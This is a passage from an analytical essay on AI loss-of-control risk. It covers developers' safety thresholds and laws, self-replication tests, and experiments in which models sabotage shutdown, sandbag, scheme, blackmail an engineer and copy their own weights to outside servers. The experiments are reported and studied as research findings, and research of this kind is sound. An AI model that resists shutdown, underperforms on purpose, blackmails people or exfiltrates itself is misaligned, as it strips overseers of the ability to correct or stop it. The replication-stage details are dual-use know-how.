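Anthropic now divides its requirements at this threshold into its own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to record all critical AI development work and search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, run ambitious security projects, test its models' goals and behaviour systematically, and publish reports with outside review. The industry recommendations include making a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use the models to cause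 a catastrophe. The company says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay development if it has, or will imminently have, a model at the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. It must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company therefore has to delay only if it knows enough about its rivals' unreleased models to conclude that they are not close to matching its own.

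*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had reached the automated-research threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as the policy allows. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier statement was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

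METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because 2 is well inside that range, the measurement cannot establish whether the pace has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

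The November decision gives a sceptic little evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because it concerns the speed of research and rests on forecasts that Anthropic has not published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the company's redactions from METR's work, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis. This reason for secrecy is serious, but for now outsiders have to take the forecasts on trust.

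### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, tracked "model autonomy" along with hacking, persuasion and weapons, and graded each from Low to Critical. A model was rated Critical for autonomy if it could replicate and earn enough to sustain itself with minimal instruction, copy its own weights out despite the security measures of the time, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI could not further develop a model rated Critical, or deploy one still rated above Medium after safeguards.

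The second version, in April 2025, separated these behaviours. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category, in which thresholds trigger safeguards, but moved replication, preventing shutdown and evading safeguards into new research categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Those conditions are close to Karnofsky's. A danger that researchers do not yet understand well may not be measurable, even if it would be severe, and then no sandbox result obliges OpenAI to take any particular action.

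Fortune (2025) reported that, under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. For tracked categories, OpenAI still promised not to deploy very capable models until it had built sufficient safeguards. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Until it did, OpenAI was supposed to halt development if a model reached the Critical level.

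OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher than Anthropic's. One way to reach it is to produce new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is far too late. At five times the normal speed, seven months contain almost three years of progress. The critique adds that OpenAI never defines a generation or "several months", and that no outside evaluator checked this category for its model GPT-5.5. It proposes that an independent body measure the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans, and that development halt when this length passes two months of working time. An outsider could check this far more easily than OpenAI's threshold, although success at long tasks is only an indirect sign that a model is speeding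 up research.

The first model to come near a Critical threshold did so in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated earlier models High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the same day that the company was rewriting the framework, so it was revising the rules for Critical models when it might already have had one.

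### Google DeepMind and the Shanghai framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its first framework, the company promised to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model came near a level before the safeguards were ready. But it did not say which safeguards each level required, so even if a model had clearly succeeded at replication, the company would have been free to choose its response.

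The second version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025, linked capability levels to recommended security measures. It replaced the replication level with two levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning working out how to get round human control to reach a goal. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, DeepMind cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Evaluators test this by checking whether a model can work out how people are monitoring it and complete a task without being noticed. DeepMind suggested using an automatic monitor to check the model's written reasoning. It said that safeguards for a model that can reason in ways no monitor can follow still needed research.

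This comes closer to shutdown evasion than the old replication level did, since a model that can evade its overseers might also prevent them from stopping it. The third version, in September 2025, made the link explicit by discussing misaligned models that interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It also extended DeepMind's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research, since these can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

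The Shanghai framework has yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. Between the lines, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control the model's release. Beyond the red line, it has to suspend development or deployment. The framework considers a model's capabilities together with where it runs and who or what might cause the harm. This helps with an ambiguity in the Beijing statement, which did not specify whether "able" refers to a model alone or with its safeguards. The Shanghai framework also ties a response to replication, which makes it stricter on this point than the second version of OpenAI's framework. But its red line, like the Western thresholds, depends on the developer to act.

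### Loss of control in law

Legislators have mostly built on AI companies' frameworks, which GovAI says served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The $1 billion threshold is a tenth of Karnofsky's lower figure. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside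 a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to report an agent that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else, unless the agent used such deception to get there.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four systemic risks, one of which is loss of control. The code lists self-replication, resistance to having goals changed and power seeking as possible sources of that risk. Developers must also define levels of risk in advance and explain what they will do at each. If a model copies out its own weights, that counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer must send a first report within five days. The code is therefore better than SB 53 at catching an escape before it does harm, but neither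 sets a single level of replication ability at which every developer must stop.

### The charge that thresholds move

Critics say that companies change their thresholds when models get close to them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but he argues that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them makes trust and coordination harder. In a second post, he calls version 3.0 of the policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. He notes that Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, had advocated the change and now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake.

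The timing supports the critics. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, two weeks after saying that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the entry-level research threshold. The current policy has no such threshold. OpenAI announced its rewrite when a model might have reached the Critical level.

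But timing alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Companies read their rules most carefully when they are about to apply them, so even honest corrections would tend to come when a threshold is near. The direction of the changes is more informative, and it is mixed. Anthropic dropped an early threshold and an unconditional duty to pause, but it added regular risk reports. Version 3.2 of its policy also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

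One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the rewrite is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can do less safety research. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, particularly when rivals are close behind. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, and it says the situation has not yet arisen. The argument also doesn't justify removing a threshold, because a company can measure a capability and publish the result without pausing.

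The other reason is that nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. But the difficulty of measuring a threshold can also be a reason to add an earlier one that is easier to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this may be sensible, but the policy does not include such a threshold.

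The strongest evidence against the charge is that Anthropic declared a threshold met in November, while it was trying to attract investors. A company determined never to cross its own lines would be unlikely to do that. However, Anthropic was legally required to tell investors about important risks, and the declaration restricted it less than it would have under the old policy, because it no longer had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It is clearer that the companies have weakened their responses to meeting a threshold than that they have weakened the thresholds themselves.

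SB 53 makes such changes more visible but does not forbid them. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A legal limit would address the argument about competition, at least for companies under the same law. Legislators would still have to define the speed of AI progress well enough for an outsider to measure it, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 shows that such measurement is still far off, even with access to a company's private data.

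## Tests of whether AI agents can replicate on their own

The large Western developers no longer tie predetermined safeguards to replication, but researchers still test it, and their findings seem to conflict. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI agents had passed the red line for self-replication. A year later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that agents were unlikely to replicate on their own in real-world conditions. The findings differ mostly because people had done more of the work in advance in some tests than in others.

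### METR's tests in 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested a group of abilities that it named "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) says an agent has these abilities to the extent that it can make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. The agent does not have to be able to steal its own weights, because METR wanted to know how bad things could get if somebody else had already leaked them.

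The researchers built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, and the tasks ranged from looking up a fact to carrying out a phishing attack. Of the 48 attempts, 9 succeeded, all on four of the easier tasks. The agents got stuck in loops, invented results and misread error messages. One tried to stop a program that it would have been running on outside the test.

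Human supervisors gave the agents no hints, but they checked any action that would affect the outside world, sometimes played the part of outsiders, and worked around faults in the tools. When a model refused a task, they rewrote the refusal as agreement and let it continue, because they were testing capability rather than propensity. In one attempt at the phishing task, this happened ten times, or in about 6% of the agent's actions.

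METR chose tasks that it thought were easier than replicating in the real world. Kinniment and colleagues concluded from the agents' failures on these tasks that all four were far from being able to replicate, but declined to conclude the same about the next generation of models.

### The Fudan claim

A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested two models with published weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was running on, and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10, with no human help after the instruction. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the agent responded to a suspected conflict between programs by shutting down its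 own underlying model.

Ten trials can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. A model that succeeds in 5 of 10 trials could have a true success rate anywhere between about 24% and 76%.

In a larger and somewhat harder follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. The agent now had to log in to a service that gave it a second, separate environment, move its files there, install missing software and start the copy. It had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the size of the model. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Two succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, and a model with only about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 3. Models that did better on a general test of ability also tended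 to replicate more often (a correlation of 0.69).

The obvious objection is that people had prepared almost everything. The researchers supplied the second environment and put the login details in the instruction. The weights were in the agent's folder, it didn't have to pay for computing power, and in the main trials nobody tried to remove the copy. A critique on LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, pointed out that the agents had not technically met METR's threshold. But it credited the team with succeeding where OpenAI had failed, and called it plausible that agents had crossed a red line of some kind.

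Pan and colleagues at Fudan reply that their test was, if anything, stricter than those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their agents had to produce a working copy of themselves, while the developers' models had to install some other, smaller model. The developers had tested their models on parts of the replication task during 2024 and early 2025 and reported that the models could do only a few. The Fudan team suspects that the developers failed to draw out what their models could do. Its own agents ran in a program that made the model plan three steps ahead and write down what it still lacked. The team published the program's full design, which the developers had not done for theirs.

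This is a good reply about copying. If weaker models can copy themselves with a slightly better program around them, the developers' low scores probably understated their models' ability. Giving the agents login details was not unusual either, since METR had given its agents accounts for most tasks. But the reply does not address the first half of METR's definition, because no Fudan agent had to earn money or use it to buy computing power.

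### RepliBench

AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, tests more of the steps in replication, but separately. Its 20 families of tasks fall into four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. For example, an agent might have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

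The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so an agent that succeeds on only 7% of its tries would score about 52%. A 7% success rate may be enough for an agent that can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, but not for one whose first mistake gets it caught.

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at installing copies and keeping access. AISI had seen no model try to replicate unprompted, which separate experiments study. It cautions that the tasks are simplified, so an agent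 that passes might still fail to replicate in the real world.

Leading models struggled to install copies of themselves in AISI's tests, even though much weaker models had managed it in Fudan's. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ, but AISI keeps the details of its riskier tests private, so outsiders cannot easily compare them.

### How both findings can be right

Uuk and colleagues describe the two studies as complementary because RepliBench covers many separate tasks, while the Fudan study covers fewer tasks that run from start to finish. Neither study shows an agent replicating for long against realistic obstacles.

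Suppose that an agent needs to get through four stages to survive in the world. It has to get the weights, get computing power, earn money to pay for it, and persist when people try to remove it. If it has an 80% chance at each stage, and the stages are independent, its chance of getting through all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41%.

If an agent must pass four independent stages to replicate and has an 80% chance at each, its chance of passing all four is 41%. At 95% for each stage, the chance is 81%. A gain of 15 percentage points at each stage therefore doubles the overall success rate, so the ability to replicate could seem distant for years and then arrive quickly.

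Averaging scores across stages can also mislead. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of three stages and a 20% chance of persisting has an average score of 76%, but it gets through all four only 17% of the time. Since AISI found models weakest at the later stages, real agents may be closer to this example than to one with four equal scores.

In their main trials, the Fudan researchers in effect set the success rate at all four stages to 100%, by supplying what the agent needed or by leaving the stage out, and tested the copying in between. Their agents did copy themselves, but they might still have had almost no chance of surviving outside the laboratory, which is what the cautious findings were about.

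The agents crossed the Beijing red line in 2024 if "assistance" means only help during the copying, but not if it also includes supplying a machine, a password and readable weights.

### The tests of 2026

In 2026, researchers began to test the stages together. In May, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which agents had to obtain their own computing power by breaking into another machine. Each agent received one instruction and then worked without human help. However, the instruction named the target, which had a single, easily exploited weakness and none of the defences that a real company would use. A run counted as a success if a copied model was answering requests on the target at the end.

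| Model | Runs | Took control of target | Copied the weights | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0%, 0% and 33%, excluding runs in which the model refused. The exclusion matters most for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82 runs. Its score falls to 15% if refusals count as failures.

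Anthropic's models could already break into these easy targets almost every time in May 2025. Over the next nine months, they got better at the copying and starting up, the part of the job that Fudan had tested. Palisade attributed most of the open-weight models' late failures to file transfers timing out or the agent running out of working memory, not to a lack of skill. An engineer could probably fix such problems without a better model.

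The 81% needs a qualification because Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and could not reach their own weights. They installed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen instead, so strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Palisade included the others to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Starting from a copy that an earlier agent had set up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. With the 19% success rate at the first step, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three. In a separate demonstration, however, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a single instruction through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade then stopped it.

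Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a commentator, Casanova-Mazet, who saw the trajectory as the new development, although other experts thought it was too soon to panic. Both reactions are reasonable, because the rise in performance from 6% to 81% is far too large to be chance, but the targets were easy from the start.

A test on a larger network produced similar results in June. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines, and had open-weight models plan each attack. The worm ran on the computing power of the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations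 of copies, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and had not tried to make the worm stealthy. Ordinary measures, such as patching and cutting off infected machines, would still have stopped its spread.

These agents had an attacker's instructions, whereas *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February, tested something closer to judgement. The agent ran a service while its copies were repeatedly terminated, and it had to notice the losses and restore the right number. The evaluators also counted how often agents made too many copies. They found a critical gap between agents' ability to copy themselves and their ability to respond correctly under pressure.

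In the most recent study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for Anthropic whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got itself or a similar model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps.

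Zhou and Freeman forecast from past rates of improvement that small models would match GLM-5.2 on this by the end of 2026. Small agents that carry their own weights from device to device might follow soon after. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics replied that the experiments did not show self-replication because the model in control had been running somewhere else. The criticism is fair, since people could stop such a network by switching off the machine that controls it. Anthropic itself stressed that it had not shown an autonomous AI spreading across real household devices, as Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes, so the dispute is mostly about the forecast.

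### When a population of copies grows

If an agent has copied itself once, people can undo that by deleting one copy. The agent becomes hard to remove only if its copies multiply faster than people find them.

Suppose there are 100 copies of an AI agent. Each week they make new copies equal to 30% of their number, and people remove 20%. The population grows by 10% a week, so it doubles in about seven weeks (1.1⁷ = 1.95) and reaches about 14,000 after a year. If people remove 35% a week instead, the population shrinks by 5% a week, and about 7 copies are left after a year, even though the agents are just as skilled.

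A low success rate is not reassuring by itself, because a copy that fails can keep trying until someone removes it. Replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, and Palisade cites an estimate that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. A copy replicating at the speed seen in the tests could make 240 to 480 attempts in 10 days. With a 6% success rate, it would create about 14 to 29 new copies.

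The calculation fails because the agent would need several hundred suitable machines to attack. A Qwen agent needs a server with enough storage for its weights and a powerful graphics processor, which few machines on the internet have. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are also reachable and poorly protected, but it did not test this. Owners of expensive processors also have more reason than most to notice when they are in use.

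Household devices matter because they are plentiful, badly protected and rarely watched, and defenders would have no central point to switch off. They are also slow, and Zhou and Freeman expect a population of AI agents running on them to take days to double.

Neither rate would stay fixed. The copies would take over the easiest machines first, which would lower the rate of founding, and defenders would learn what to look for. The copies might also improve, or use stolen money to rent machines legitimately. An estimate of growth based on the first week could therefore be much too high or much too low.

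### Is replication necessary for catastrophe, or sufficient?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR calls the ability to replicate "a likely precursor to significant misalignment risk", a passage that Pan and colleagues quote. METR argues that an agent with bad goals can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and shut it down, and that replication increases the harm it could do by giving it ways to avoid shutdown.

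Replication increases the harm that agents could do, but it is not sufficient for catastrophe. The population may shrink, as in the example with 35% removed, and one that grows still has to do something terrible. Kinniment and colleagues suggested that with years of running time and perhaps millions of copies, agents could pay for faster computers, train better successors or improve their skill at designing biological weapons. They could also do great damage by committing ordinary crimes, such as blackmail and fraud, in very large numbers. Each of these requires abilities that no replication test measures.

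Replication is also not strictly necessary for an AI agent to pose a catastrophic risk. A person who wants to cause harm can run a model on rented machines, so the model does not need to escape. A model could also do damage without leaving its developer, and Robert Wiblin has discussed how one might start an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company. METR's argument assumes that people can shut down an agent that has not replicated. If a hospital or an army depended on a system so heavily that nobody dared to stop it, the system could already do a great deal of harm without replicating.

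Replication removes the simplest remedy. A sceptic can accept this and still think the risk is small if they expect the later steps to be hard or removing the copies to be quick. People who are more concerned may want a tripwire at replication even if they agree that it isn't enough to cause a catastrophe, because it may be the last point at which one company can deal with the problem by itself.

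### What a pass and a fail show

A failure on an easy replication test is more informative than a pass, as with developers' easier tests for weapons. The failures in METR's 2023 study nearly ruled out that those agents could replicate on their own. RepliBench and the Palisade targets are also easier than real replication, but the best agents now pass much of them. These results are less reassuring than the earlier failures, but they don't prove that the agents could replicate outside a test.

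An agent that fails a replication test may still be able to replicate. If it fails ten trials out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and 21 of the 32 models that Fudan tested failed all ten. Further training can also turn a fail into a pass. In METR's study, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few tasks that an earlier version could not, although OpenAI had not trained it to replicate. Developers who rely on a fail therefore need to repeat the test when the model or its set-up changes, and again as time passes.

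Passing one of these tests shows only that the agent can do the steps people left to it. A criminal releasing the agent could do the rest, but an agent acting on its own would have to do every step itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would first have to obtain their own weights and then find hardware powerful enough to run them. In most of these tests, people had also told the agent to replicate. Pan and colleagues report one trial in which an agent copied itself without that instruction, but they had told it to keep its system running through an upgrade that would shut it down. Stuart Russell, whom they also quote, would forbid even failed attempts to replicate because they reveal an unacceptable intent, but an agent that copies itself on instruction doesn't reveal such an intent.

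The largest gap in these tests is that they measure how well agents set up copies of themselves but not how fast people remove those copies, and the outcome in the population example depended on the removal rate. Nobody can responsibly measure that rate on the open internet. Researchers could approximate it by giving a team of defenders a closed network and a realistic budget, releasing an agent into the network, and counting the copies each week.

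## Experiments on shutdown evasion and self-exfiltration

To study propensity, researchers don't tell the agent to replicate. They give it another job, let it discover that someone plans to shut down, replace or retrain it, and record what it does. The company, emails and servers are usually fictional.

An experiment like this can show that a model does something under given conditions, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, which also depends on how often those conditions arise. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 84% of runs of some scenario. If one real session in a thousand resembled the scenario, the model would blackmail someone about once in 1,200 sessions. If one in a million did, it would do so about once in 1.2 million. Nobody has measured how common such situations are.

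A single scenario also can't show that a lasting goal causes the behaviour. An agent might resist shutdown because it aims to keep running, because someone told it to finish a task, or because it is acting out a story that seems to call for resistance. Under each explanation, the agent would respond differently to changes in the scenario, so comparing variants of an experiment is usually more informative than looking at its headline figure.

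### Apollo Research's tests of scheming

In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests of "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes one of the scenarios. Apollo gave a model the goal of making public transport more efficient and told it to do this "at all costs", adding that "nothing else matters". The model then found information suggesting that its developers had a conflicting goal. It could act against them by doing something unethical, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, and models sometimes did.

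In another scenario, the model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research, but also learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo reported scheming of some kind in five models: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

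The wording of the transport instruction makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that disables its overseer after being told that nothing else matters has arguably done what it was told. A few clear cases are enough to support Apollo's conclusion about capability, that models "can recognize scheming as a viable strategy". Apollo also concluded that models "readily engage" in scheming, but the transport scenario supports this claim about propensity only for models given similar orders. The finding still matters because real users also give sweeping orders, and an agent that takes "at all costs" literally could be dangerous even without a goal of its own.

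Apollo also relied on the reasoning that models write before they act, arguing that it shows very clearly that the models understand they are scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers dispute whether this text reflects how a model reaches its decisions. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned it in only 20–30% of those cases. A model's written reasoning, whether it looks incriminating or innocent, may therefore not give the real cause of its action.

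### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, which also ran the 2026 hacking and replication tests, used a much simpler scenario. It gave OpenAI's o3 basic maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, News Ghana reports.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then extended the experiment to 13 models. Thorstad (2026) gives the main results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A run counted as resistance if the model answered more problems after it should have shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. They tried several other wordings on Grok 4.

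| What the researchers told Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if that interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown, with the instruction placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The last row shows the strangest result, as Grok 4 became less obedient when the instruction was moved to the system prompt. A system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer or business gives a model, and it is supposed to carry more authority than a user's message.

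Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, suspected that the models had found the instructions unclear, because Palisade had told them both to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down. The researchers added a line to the strengthened shutdown request explaining that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. According to Thorstad, this eliminated resistance in all three of the leading models they tested. Telling the models that they were being shut down so that people could wipe them and install a more capable system also eliminated resistance. The second result is particularly informative because a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing this.

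Palisade responded to the charge of ambiguity by saying that it had tried clearer instructions, and they did not always work. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown may be difficult to eliminate in some leading systems and some situations. Petr Lebedev, a Palisade spokesperson quoted by News Ghana, said that a safe AI system should stop a task when somebody asks it to, a standard that a system fails even if it misunderstood the instruction. He said it was worrying that systems in 2025 did not stop when asked.

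Ambiguous instructions explain most of the resistance from o3 and GPT-5, since adding one sentence almost eliminated it. They explain Grok 4's behaviour less well, because the model still resisted in two thirds of runs after Palisade had stated explicitly that shutdown took priority over the task. But a more emphatic sentence cut Grok 4's rate to 2%, so it did not behave like a system determined to survive either. News Ghana reports that researchers increasingly favour a third explanation, that training teaches some models to put completing tasks ahead of carefully following instructions. This would not require any wish to survive, but it would still be a serious fault, because someone trying to stop an agent in an emergency can't be expected to try five wordings.

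Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. But he denies that Palisade's experiment gives much support to the claim that they would resist when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. The models in the experiment had only maths problems to finish, and continuing did no significant harm. A catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so an agent might refuse to abandon maths problems but still stop to avoid a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to generalising so far from a small task. However, it is reassuring only if the agent recognises the danger, and people may want to shut an agent down because it has failed to recognise it.

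Thorstad also points out that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models, and that the results for the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is true of the runs with clear instructions, but without those instructions, o3 and GPT-5 resisted almost every time.

### Blackmail and self-exfiltration in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card describing how it had tested the model. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and others suggesting that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, it did so even after learning that its replacement would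 have similar values.

Because the model made these threats openly, they do not fit the usual definition of scheming, which requires concealment. News Ghana reports that the model behaved this way when more conventional ways of avoiding replacement were unavailable, so the 84% rate applies to a model with few other options.

The self-exfiltration findings came from scenarios that differ in how much they show about a model's tendency to escape. In several instances, Opus 4 made unauthorised copies of its weights on fictional outside servers when it believed that Anthropic would retrain it in ways that contradicted its values. After learning that it would be used to develop military weapons, it recorded in a log that it had backed itself up to preserve an AI system aligned with beneficial purposes. In another scenario, the model started out believing that it had already left Anthropic's servers,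 and The Decoder reports that it made backups and documented its "ethical decisions" without being asked. This scenario shows what the model does after an escape, but not that it would try to escape.

The weapons scenario is harder to judge than Apollo's transport scenario because the model justified copying itself by appealing to good values, and many people would agree that an AI system shouldn't help make certain weapons. But refusing the work would have been enough to express that view. By copying its weights, the model would have put itself beyond correction, even where its judgement was wrong.

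Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4 for Anthropic and, according to News Ghana, found that the model schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had encountered. Apollo recommended against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic changed the model before release. Jan Leike, who heads safety work at Anthropic, acknowledged the remaining behaviours but said he thought the company had ended up "in a really good spot".

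### Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published later in 2025, showed that Opus 4 was not unusual. It put 16 models from several developers into similar simulated companies. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the researchers told each model that a company had bought it to work as an autonomous email agent, and gave it a harmless aim, such as promoting American manufacturing. The model could read the company's emails, send messages and carry out commands. The scenarios then gave it a way to fulfil its aim or avoid being shut down through misconduct. Essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or worse.

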